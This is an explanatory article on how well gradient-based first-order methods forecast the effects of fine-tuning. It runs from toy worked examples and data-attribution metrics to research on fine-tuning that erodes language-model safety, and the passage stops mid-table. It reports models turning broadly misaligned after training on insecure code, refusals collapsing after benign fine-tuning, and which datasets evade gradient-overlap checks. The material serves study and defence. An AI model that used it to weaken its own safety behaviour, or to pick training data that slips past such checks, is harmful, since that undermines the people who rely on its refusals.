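# How accurately first-order methods predict the effects of fine-tuning once a model's features change

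## What is a first-order forecast of fine-tuning, and what does it predict?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a smaller and more specific dataset. Before fine-tuning, a developer would like to know what will change besides the task that the data teach. Reading the dataset can be a poor way to find out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a language model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) defines the research task of predicting from the training data,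 before training, whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned.

First-order forecasts use derivatives of the model, computed before training, to estimate the effects of fine-tuning. They are meant to take less compute than training the model and testing it, which the developer can always do instead.

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Features are the internal quantities it computes along the way. The starting weights, θ₀, are the weights just before fine-tuning, whether the model is only pretrained or already follows instructions. The loss L measures how badly the outputs fit the training data, and its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way against the gradient, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Each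 step normally uses a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a popular alternative, freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices.

### One expansion, three forecasts

Let m be a probe: an output, or a score computed from outputs, on an input that is not in the training data. It might be the log-probability of a harmful answer to a question about history. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δθ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

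m(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ m(θ₀) + ∇m(θ₀) · Δθ.

Applying the same expansion to every output of the network gives the linearized model, whose outputs are linear in the weights but usually not in the inputs. All three forecasts below use this expansion, each with a different substitute for Δθ.

**One-step prediction.** Here Δθ is a single step of gradient descent, −η∇L(θ₀), so the probe changes by

Δm ≈ −η ∇m(θ₀) · ∇L(θ₀).

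A step that lowers the loss also lowers the probe if the gradients of the loss and the probe point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The loss gradient is an average over training examples, so the prediction splits into one contribution per example, and a developer can rank the examples by contribution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that the prediction's error is of order η², where η is the learning rate, as long as the gradients stay bounded. Halving the learning rate halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter.

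The formula has to match the optimizer. Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by that weight's recent gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) approximates early Adam steps by the sign of the gradient alone, and Nadaf's forecast likewise uses −sign(∇L) as the direction of the first step. Because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs, the prediction no longer splits neatly into shares.

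**Kernel regression.** For a single training example x′, the chain rule separates the loss gradient into two factors: the gradient of the model's output f, and a number χ that says how far the output is from its target. One step on x′ then changes the output at another input x by −η χ K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The table of these inner products is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. It measures how similar inputs are, based on the network's gradients. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one training step on a "4" visibly changes the model's output for a "9" but barely changes its output for a "0".

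If the kernel stays constant, the steps of a whole run add up in a simple way, since only the gaps between outputs and targets change. For squared loss and very small steps, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the result in closed form. After training time t the linearized model's output is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (Y − f₀(X)),

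where X and Y are the training inputs and targets, f₀ is the model before training, and K without arguments is the kernel among the training examples. For small t the factor I − e^(−ηKt) is close to ηKt, and the formula falls back to the one-step prediction multiplied by t. For large t the exponential vanishes, which leaves ordinary kernel regression on the gaps Y − f₀(X). The developer gets the end point of the run without running it.

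Forecasting a whole fine-tuning run requires more than forecasting a single step. Malladi and colleagues give two conditions. Each update must change the output almost linearly, and the output gradients must stay close to their values at θ₀ throughout training. They call the second condition "fixed features". They also prove that when both conditions hold for plain gradient descent, LoRA with a large enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged, so the same forecast covers full and LoRA fine-tuning.

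**Influence function.** Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from the other end of training. Suppose the weights have reached θ*, the minimum of the average loss over n examples, and someone then raises the weight of one example z by a small amount ε. The minimum moves by −ε H⁻¹∇L(z; θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal on a probe is

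Δm ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ*).

The inverse matrix accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. For the same gradient, removing z moves the weights very little in directions where the loss on those examples curves steeply, and much further where it is nearly flat. The derivation requires that θ* is a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex. Neural networks break the convexity condition, so practitioners add a constant λ to the diagonal of H, which is called damping. They also often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only the first derivatives of the network's outputs and the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This version is still a first-order forecast in the sense used here.

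*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives the one-step prediction and the influence function from the same approximation of the training loss. It expands the loss around the given weights and adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖Δθ‖² on the weight change Δθ. Keeping only the gradient term gives the inner product of the one-step prediction, with 1/λ as the learning rate. Keeping the curvature term as well gives the influence function. As λ grows, the curvature matters less, and the two formulas agree up to a constant factor.

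### Three different counterfactuals

Discussions of "the effect of the data" often conflate the effect of one training step on a probe, the effect of a whole fine-tuning run compared with no run, and the effect of removing certain examples from the run. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune at all needs to know the effect of the run, while one cleaning a dataset needs to know the effect of removal.

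The answers can differ even for a model with a single weight. Suppose the model outputs θx for input x, starts at θ = 0, and trains on two identical examples with input 1 and target 1, under the loss ½(θ − 1)². The probe is the model's output at input 2.

- One step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probe by 0.2.
- Training to convergence takes the weight to 1 and raises the probe by 2.
- Removing one of the two examples before training to convergence changes the result by 0, because its twin leads the weight to the same place.

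The model is exactly linear, so changing features do not contribute to the disagreement. Using a forecast made for one question to answer another is a separate error. For example, multiplying the one-step prediction by 100 steps gives 20, ten times the true effect of the run, because the steps shrink as training closes the gap to the target.

The same toy model shows why influence functions are less suited to the starting weights than to trained ones. At the trained weight, the gradient of each example is zero, and the formula correctly predicts that removing one has no effect. At the starting weight, θ = 0, it wrongly gives −1, as if dropping one of the twins would halve the gain. The error arises because the derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, and before fine-tuning it is far from one. Wei and colleagues derive a more general expression for weights that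 are not at a minimum. Its extra term is the example's own curvature multiplied by the movement that training on the full dataset would cause. This term cancels the error exactly in the toy model, but existing methods leave it out. A real network requires the further assumption that the curvature at the starting weights resembles the curvature where training ends.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the influence function formula describes a local adjustment from the trained weights, whereas researchers usually compare it with retraining from scratch. The two can produce different weights in a neural network, since many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. They find that influence estimates match a different target much better, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which penalizes changes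 to the weights and to the model's other predictions.

Which method looks best can depend on the effect being predicted. Influence functions generally outperform plain gradient products when the test is retraining the model. Wei and colleagues instead trained a finished model a little further, with and without a given example, and compared the results. Gradient products reached a higher peak agreement with those results than influence functions did, provided the additional training was short.

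### How researchers score a forecast

The least demanding test of a forecast is whether the probe moved in the predicted direction, and passing it may mean little. In Nadaf's experiments, every update direction built from real text, including harmless chat, raised the model's misalignment score at the first step. Always predicting an increase would have been correct for that step without looking at the data.

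Rank correlation asks for more. Spearman's version replaces the predicted and actual changes by their ranks and measures how well the two orderings agree, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated one. The standard benchmark for data attribution, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), builds on it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the score, which takes four steps to compute:

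1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the probe.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, and average it over probes.

The addition in step 3 assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. The twins above violate this assumption, since removing either one alone does nothing but removing both cancels the whole run.

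LDS values also depend on noise in retraining, because two runs on the same subset differ in random initialization and data order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that when R runs per subset are averaged, the remaining noise reduces the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is here the variance of the noise between runs divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and at 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2. By that formula, with five runs per subset, a perfect forecast would score about 0.77 on the image task and about 0.96 on the language task. A low published score can therefore reflect noisy retraining as much as a bad method, and scores from different benchmarks are hard to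 compare.

None of this tests the size of an effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged, and therefore adds squared-error measures. A forecast can have a perfect LDS even if it is ten times too small or misses a shift common to all the subsets, which may be fine-tuning's main effect for the developer. Wei and colleagues use the cosine between predicted and actual effects, which depends on their relative sizes but not their overall scale. The developer needs an absolute error, in the units of the probe, to know whether a harmful behaviour will become slightly or much more common.

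The gap between the forecast and the actual result can be large. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecast that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time after tuning, but the actual rate was 63.4%. The method does not use gradients, but the result illustrates the pattern well, because the method correctly warned of the behaviour but predicted little more than a third of its actual rate.

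When the kernel changes during fine-tuning, a first-order forecast should still rank effects more accurately than it predicts their size. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model changes in overall magnitude during fine-tuning while its direction stays very stable. If every entry of the kernel grows by the same factor, training follows the path that the initial kernel predicts, only faster. A forecast for a fixed number of steps then gets the amount of change wrong but can still order the examples correctly. Ren makes a similar and fairly weak assumption, that the ranking of influences between examples stays stable even when their strengths do not. In his digit experiments, the average size of the kernel changed a lot after the first 30 epochs, but the ranking across digits stayed relatively stable.

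A last difficulty is choosing the probe. Developers care about rates of behaviour, such as the share of answers that a judge, often another language model, marks as harmful. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned when the judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. A rate with cut-offs like these has no usable gradient, so first-order methods can't forecast it directly. Nadaf instead forecasts the average log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers minus that of matched aligned answers.

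A smooth score such as a log-probability margin can fail to track the rate of misaligned answers it stands in for. The first training step on insecure code raised Nadaf's margin more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. After training, the judge marked 1.8 to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models as misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% from the educational ones. That is the opposite order, if the difference is real. Even when a forecast predicts a smooth score well, the link between that score and behaviour needs a separate test.

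### The lazy regime and kernel drift

The linearized model always tracks the real one at the very beginning of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. The loss then falls substantially while the output gradients hardly change, so kernel regression at the starting weights is a sound forecast of the whole run.

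For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a sufficient condition for lazy training. The distance between the model's initial outputs and their targets, multiplied by the size of the model's second derivative and divided by the square of the size of its first derivative, must be far below 1. Fine-tuning might meet this condition when training from scratch does not, because the outputs of a pretrained model that almost solves the task start close to their targets. Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks, assuming that a suitable prompt makes the new task a special case of pretraining. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses language-model fine-tuning as regression with a constant kernel. However, in the bound that Chizat and colleagues derive for squared loss over a fixed training time, the possible gap between the real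 and the linearized outputs grows with the square of the number of steps, which is a reason for caution about runs of many epochs.

The easiest way to check whether a run is lazy is to record how far the weights move, but *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) calls this only indirect evidence, because small changes in the weights can in principle rotate the kernel. The direct measure is kernel drift, the change in the empirical kernel between the start and a later point of training. Lee and colleagues compute it as the size of the difference between the two kernels divided by the size of the initial one. They find that in small networks that start from random weights, drift is almost inversely proportional to layer width. A pretrained model has a fixed width and weights that are far from random, so this result does not guarantee small drift in fine-tuning.

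*Where You Backpropagate Matters* instead uses kernel alignment, which is usually the cosine similarity between the two kernels. The cosine doesn't depend on scale, so if every entry of the kernel doubles, the relative change is 100% but the cosine is still 1. High alignment therefore supports a forecast's ranking of examples more than its estimate of how large their effects will be.

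## Why does the forecast go wrong when features change?

Kernel drift is only one of the reasons why a forecast can miss, and some of the others would remain even if a model's features never moved. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step into factors, which makes the reasons easier to separate. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses, a step on a training input x with answer y changes the log-probabilities π at another input x′ by

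Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G, the residual, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes it as the direction and size of the adjustment at x. K, the empirical kernel, determines how the adjustment at x changes the logits at x′. A converts that change in logits into a change in log-probabilities, and it depends on the probabilities the model already assigns at x′.

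All three factors can change during training. The one-step prediction holds all of them at their starting values, whereas a model with linearized logits holds only K. A forecast of a whole run can go wrong in four main ways:

- The residual shrinks as the model fits the data, so later steps are smaller than the first.
- The kernel drifts, because the gradients of the outputs change along with the weights.
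- Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the plain kernel describes a different optimizer from the one in use.
- Developers usually care about sampled answers, which depend on log-probabilities in a strongly nonlinear way.

### A model with two weights

The first two errors appear together in a model with only two weights, a and b. Its output is f = ab, and both weights start at 1. Training brings the output to the target of 4 under the loss ½(f − 4)². The probe is the weight a.

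The gradient of the output is (b, a), so the kernel is a² + b², which equals 2 at the start. This model is the smallest case of the two-layer linear network that Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) analyse in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*. For very small steps, they describe the change in the output as df/dt = −K_t(f − y), where y is the target and K_t is the kernel at time t.

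The three calculations give very different answers:

- A single step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3. Repeating that step 20 times predicts a rise of 6.
- The linearized model has the output 1 + Δa + Δb. Both weights have the same gradient, so they share the required increase of 3 equally, and a rises by 1.5.
- In the real model, a and b stay equal throughout training. The run ends when a² = 4, so a rises by 1. Meanwhile the kernel grows from 2 to 8.

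The repeated step overshoots by 5. Of this, 4.5 comes from keeping the residual at its starting size and 0.5 from keeping the features fixed. In this example, letting the residual shrink removes most of the forecast's error, even without information about how the features change.

The errors can also cancel. The table shows how much a rises after different numbers of gradient descent updates, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

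| Updates | First step repeated | Linearized model | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 1.48 | 1.00 |

After two updates, the crudest forecast is almost perfect, but by accident. Before the second update, the residual has shrunk from 3 to 2.31 while b has grown from 1 to 1.3, so their product has barely changed. After five updates, the linearized model is also nearly right by accident. It lags behind the real run at first, because the growing kernel speeds up that run, and later overshoots it. A forecast may therefore match training at one checkpoint even though the features it relies on have changed a lot.

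The overshoot at the end comes from a change in the kernel's direction, since growth of the kernel alone would only speed up training. The kernel entry linking the probe to the training example is b, which doubles, while the training example's entry with itself quadruples. The first entry divided by the second is how far the probe moves per unit of change in the training example's output. This ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and averages 1/3 over the run, so when the output changes by 3, the probe moves by 3 × 1/3 = 1.

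Whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on the probe. If the probe were a³, the first-order forecast for the end of training would be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, but the probe's value in the real model would rise by 7. The forecast would then be too low, even though the run and the drift are the same.

In real training, the way the kernel changes also depends on the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with full-batch gradient descent and found that larger learning rates left the final kernel more closely aligned with the training targets. Two runs on the same data can therefore start with the same kernel and end with different ones, and a forecast from the starting kernel cannot predict that difference.

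### Errors that remain when features stay fixed

Adam can make the forecast wrong even when the model is linear. Suppose the output is w₁ + 0.1w₂, the target is 1 above the starting output, and the probe is w₂. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which raises w₂ by 0.099. Adam largely cancels the differences in gradient size and moves both weights equally, which raises w₂ by 0.909. The plain kernel predicts 0.099 for either optimizer, so its forecast for Adam is too low by a factor of about nine. Malladi and colleagues therefore use a kernel based on gradient signs for Adam.

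Sampling also causes errors, because a response's probability is not linear in its log-odds. If a model's log-odds of complying with a request rather than refusing are −4, it complies with probability 1.8%. Fine-tuning that raises the log-odds by 4 raises this probability to 50%. A first-order forecast of the probability multiplies the same change by the starting slope, about 0.018, and so predicts an increase of about 7.1 percentage points, to only 8.9%.

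The developer can avoid this by forecasting the log-odds and converting them to a probability at the end. However, errors in the log-odds can then cause large errors in the probability. Forecasting a rise of 2 instead of 4 gives a probability of 11.9% when the true one is 50%. If the model always outputs its most likely token, the answer does not change until the log-odds cross zero. Longer answers are even harder to forecast because each token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* limits its analysis to the first token for this reason.

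Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, observed such a crossing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, after which it produced no unsafe answers to the harmful requests in their benchmark. When they then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it answered 59.6% of those requests unsafely.

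After fine-tuning, the highest logit among typical refusal words at the first token of the answer still rose through the later layers. The highest logit among typical compliance words rose further, so the margin between the two changed sign. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the share of unsafe answers to 2.1% without any change to the weights. For a probe like this, a modest error in forecasting the margin can produce a large error in the predicted behaviour.

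### When the first-order forecast is zero

In the examples so far, the forecast at least predicts that the probe will move, but it can also be exactly zero for a fine-tuning run that does serious damage.

Let q be the weight that the training task mainly uses, and let p be a weight that safety depends on. Both start at 0. The training loss is −q − γqp and the harm is ½λp², where the constant γ measures how strongly the task couples the two weights and λ measures how sharply the harm depends on p.

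At the start, the gradient of the training loss is (−1, 0), so the first step moves only q. The gradient of the harm is zero, so the one-step prediction is also zero and stays zero however many times it is repeated. Adding the curvature of the harm does not help, because the curvature multiplies the predicted movement in p, which is zero.

Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the weights follow

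dq/dt = 1 + γp and dp/dt = γq,

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Early in training q is close to t, so p grows as γt²/2 and the harm as λγ²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and γ = 0.1, the harm is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Training twice as long makes it 16 times larger.

The forecast omits the mixed second derivative of the training loss with respect to q and p. This derivative is −γ, so progress on q gradually creates a gradient along p. A gradient taken partway through the run would reveal the danger, though not its full size. At t = 1 the harm is rising at a rate of 0.5, and extending that rate to t = 2 gives a forecast of 0.625, which is less than a third of the true value.

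Measuring how far the weights have moved would be less useful here, because a movement of 1 along q leaves the loss unchanged, whereas the same movement along p raises it by 50. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar pattern in narrow fine-tuning, where weight changes of similar size can have very different effects on broad capabilities.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

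In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues (February 2026) generalize this mechanism to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They argue that fine-tuning can do more damage than a random update would, because fine-tuning updates are not random and the directions to which safety is sensitive move. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, a random update should hardly affect it. They prove a version of this, in which a random update of length η to a model with n weights causes an average loss of safety of η²/2n times the trace of the Fisher matrix.

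The Fisher matrix F describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond when its weights move in each direction. It is the average, over inputs and outputs, of the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by its own transpose. Springer and colleagues assume that the model before fine-tuning is already optimal for a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests. A small weight change Δθ then reduces the skill by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with no linear term because the slope is zero at an optimum.

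The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace, which is the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d leading eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the others sum to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient hardly overlaps with the sensitive subspace, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
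3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^(1/2) P ∇g g‖ is at least some positive number κ.

The product ∇g g in the third part is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss multiplied by the gradient of that loss. It describes how the direction of training changes as the weights move. The example with q and p satisfies all three parts, with d = 1, ε = 0 and κ = γ√λ = 1.

The quadratic drift theorem follows from expanding the training path in time:

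θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + O(t³).

Under the second part of the condition, the term in t contributes almost nothing within the sensitive subspace, while the third part ensures that the term in t² does contribute. The movement into that subspace, weighted by F^(1/2), is therefore at least κt²/2, minus a small term proportional to εt and a remainder of order t³. Because the safety loss depends on the square of this movement, it grows at least in proportion to κ²t⁴, which is the quartic corollary. In the example, half the square of κt²/2 is t⁴/8, which matches the harm of 0.125 at t = 1.

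If the fine-tuning gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the loss grows in proportion to t² instead, and a measurement before training can detect the overlap. The condition describes runs where that measurement would find no overlap. It also applies to defences that project updates away from sensitive directions but identify those directions only once, before training.

### What the experiments show

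Springer and colleagues test two parts of this account experimentally: whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank, and whether overlap with it tracks the loss of safety.

For the first, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, and compressed them with a random projection. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off steeply in every layer. Some of this is unavoidable, since a matrix made from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues ran the same analysis on both safety prompts and science questions, which gives a more informative comparison. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science, so safety does appear to be more concentrated.

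For the second test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets. Three were benign: dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and school mathematics problems. Three looked less harmful than they were: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The seventh was openly harmful. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

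| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
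| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Every run also has an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the change in the weights and F is the projected Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning, the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets had clearly higher scores than the benign ones. The selected Alpaca examples did not have unusually high scores, although they raised the harm ratings about as much as the bad advice did. School mathematics was also among the datasets with low overlap, yet its harm rating on Qwen was 3.42, close to the ratings for bad advice. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

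Calculating the overlap score requires the weight change, ΔW, from a finished training run, so a developer can use it as a warning before any safety evaluation but not before training. A forecast made before training would have to use a predicted change in place of ΔW, and according to the paper's theory, a first-order prediction would miss the part of the change that matters.

Springer and colleagues' experiments do not test the drift theorem or the quartic law. They did not measure the coupling κ, which they say would take too much computation for LoRA runs, and they compared models after training rather than tracking harm during it. Their results support the idea that some weight directions matter more for safety than others, but provide little evidence about whether curvature causes training to move the weights in those directions.

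### How general is the argument?

Assuming that the starting model is optimal for each safety skill removes the linear term from the safety loss, so the skill's gradient cannot predict how training on any dataset will affect that skill. Real models are not optimal. In Guo and colleagues' tests, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests before any further training. An appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes a weaker assumption, a lower bound on the loss that holds for small changes in every direction. But that bound also forces the slope to be zero, since otherwise a small step in the direction that lowers the loss would violate it.

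When the slope is nonzero, fine-tuning can improve safety at first and reduce it later, so a first-order forecast can end up with the wrong sign. Adding the term −0.2q to the harm in the second example makes the forecast a steady improvement of 0.2 per unit of time. At t = 1 the model is slightly safer, by about 0.075, but at t = 2 it is worse by about 1.6.

The quartic law also applies only early in training, when t is large enough for the quadratic drift to exceed the small initial overlap but small enough for the remainder to be negligible. Behaviour can level off well before a long run ends. With full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples and 71.2% after training on 5,000.

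Even early in training, the three parts of the condition are not quite enough to guarantee the quartic law. Suppose the harm in the second example were instead ½λ(p − γq²/2)². Its slope and curvature at the starting weights are the same as before, so the condition holds with the same κ. But the harmless region is now a curve, and the training path almost follows it. At t = 2 the harm is about 0.0002, whereas the quartic law gives 2. The example is contrived, but it shows how much the harm can depend on the way the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Springer and colleagues treat the rotation of these directions in an appendix, where the law holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation, which it does not in this example.

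Real fine-tuning may not meet this condition. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama on the 100 that matched least. The models then gave unsafe answers to between 52.7% and 54.6% of harmful requests, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on random examples. With another selection method, the range was 61.8% to 70.6%, and one of the three versions did worse than with random data. The starting gradients therefore helped predict the harm, but avoiding the worst examples prevented less than half of it. Second-order drift could explain this result, but so could an ordinary first-order effect, since the lowest overlap within a dataset need not be close to zero.

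Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, cast doubt on whether any subspace is specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update along those directions. Compared with a random part of the same size, this part improved mathematics more in the first case and increased harmfulness more in the second. Removing the same directions from an update on mixed data reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, and lowered mathematical accuracy more.

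The result uses directions taken from past weight changes, not from the Fisher matrix, so it does not directly contradict the theory. But it makes the second part of the condition look less typical. If the directions that matter for safety also matter for learning in general, a useful fine-tuning gradient may well overlap with them from the start, and the damage would begin at first order.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives more direct evidence on curvature, from a very small language model, Pythia-70M. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained it on its pretraining data again and split the change in the fine-tuning loss at each step into first- and second-order parts. The second-order part became more important as the share of narrow data in the earlier fine-tuning mix increased. This part involves the curvature of the loss being measured, while the coupling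 in Springer and colleagues' theory, also a "second-order" term, involves the curvature of the loss being trained.

The strongest claim in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is that alignment fragility is intrinsic to gradient descent on curved surfaces. The proofs support only the narrower claim that safety declines where the condition and the surrounding assumptions hold, and the experiments fit this narrower claim. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in their results two of the four Llama runs with LoRA on Alpaca or benign task data ended at 1.10, just below the starting score of 1.11. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the unsafe share for Llama from 6.2% to 2.4%, and training on 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the unsafe share was 7.3% before training, 4.5% after training on 100 examples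 and 9.1% after training on 5,000. A delayed rise is consistent with the theory, but two points are too few to establish that the rise follows a fourth power.

Four of the same researchers are more careful in a June 2026 abstract (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues). They call the condition sufficient for degradation and write that fixed first-order protection "can fail".

The theory also allows for training that keeps harm below a limit. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, uses the same quadratic formula to define a region of weight changes that keep the estimated safety loss below a chosen level. In the original q and p example, a limit of 0.125 means keeping p between −0.05 and 0.05. Unconstrained training leaves this region at about t = 1, but an optimizer that checks the boundary can continue along q indefinitely. The guarantee is only as reliable as the Fisher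 matrix used to compute it, which goes out of date if the sensitive directions change.

The evidence on how much the features change is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training had reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues for safety by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer by a factor of 11.2, while many middle layers became even flatter. Some of this may reflect the residual more than the features, because their Fisher estimate uses squared gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which are small when the model refuses with confidence and grow when it stops doing so. The lost refusals could therefore have partly caused the sharpening, rather than resulted from it. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*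 that fine-tuned models largely keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, which would make a Fisher matrix from the starting weights useful for longer.

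## Do empirical kernels at the starting weights match full fine-tuning?

If a model's features hardly change, kernel regression at the starting weights should produce nearly the same model as fine-tuning. Researchers usually check this by comparing accuracy, the share of test inputs that each model classifies correctly.

The theory began with infinitely wide networks that start from random weights. Their kernels did well on datasets of a few hundred examples but underperformed on standard tasks. Pretrained weights gave better results. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (*More Than a Toy*, 2022) computed empirical kernels at pretrained weights, and Malladi and colleagues report that these kernels came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

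### Fourteen tasks for one language model

Malladi and colleagues ran the same comparison on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that predicts masked words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank prompts. For a film review, they added "It was ___." and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. For each task they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned for 32 steps per training example in batches of two to eight, or 64 to 256 epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

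The table gives average accuracies (%) for eight of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and plain stochastic gradient descent. In the entailment tasks, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The last column is the kernel's improvement over the starting model divided by the improvement from fine-tuning.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuned | Kernel | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
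| MR (film reviews) | 71.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 106% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 95% |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93% |
| RTE (entailment) | 53.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 85% |
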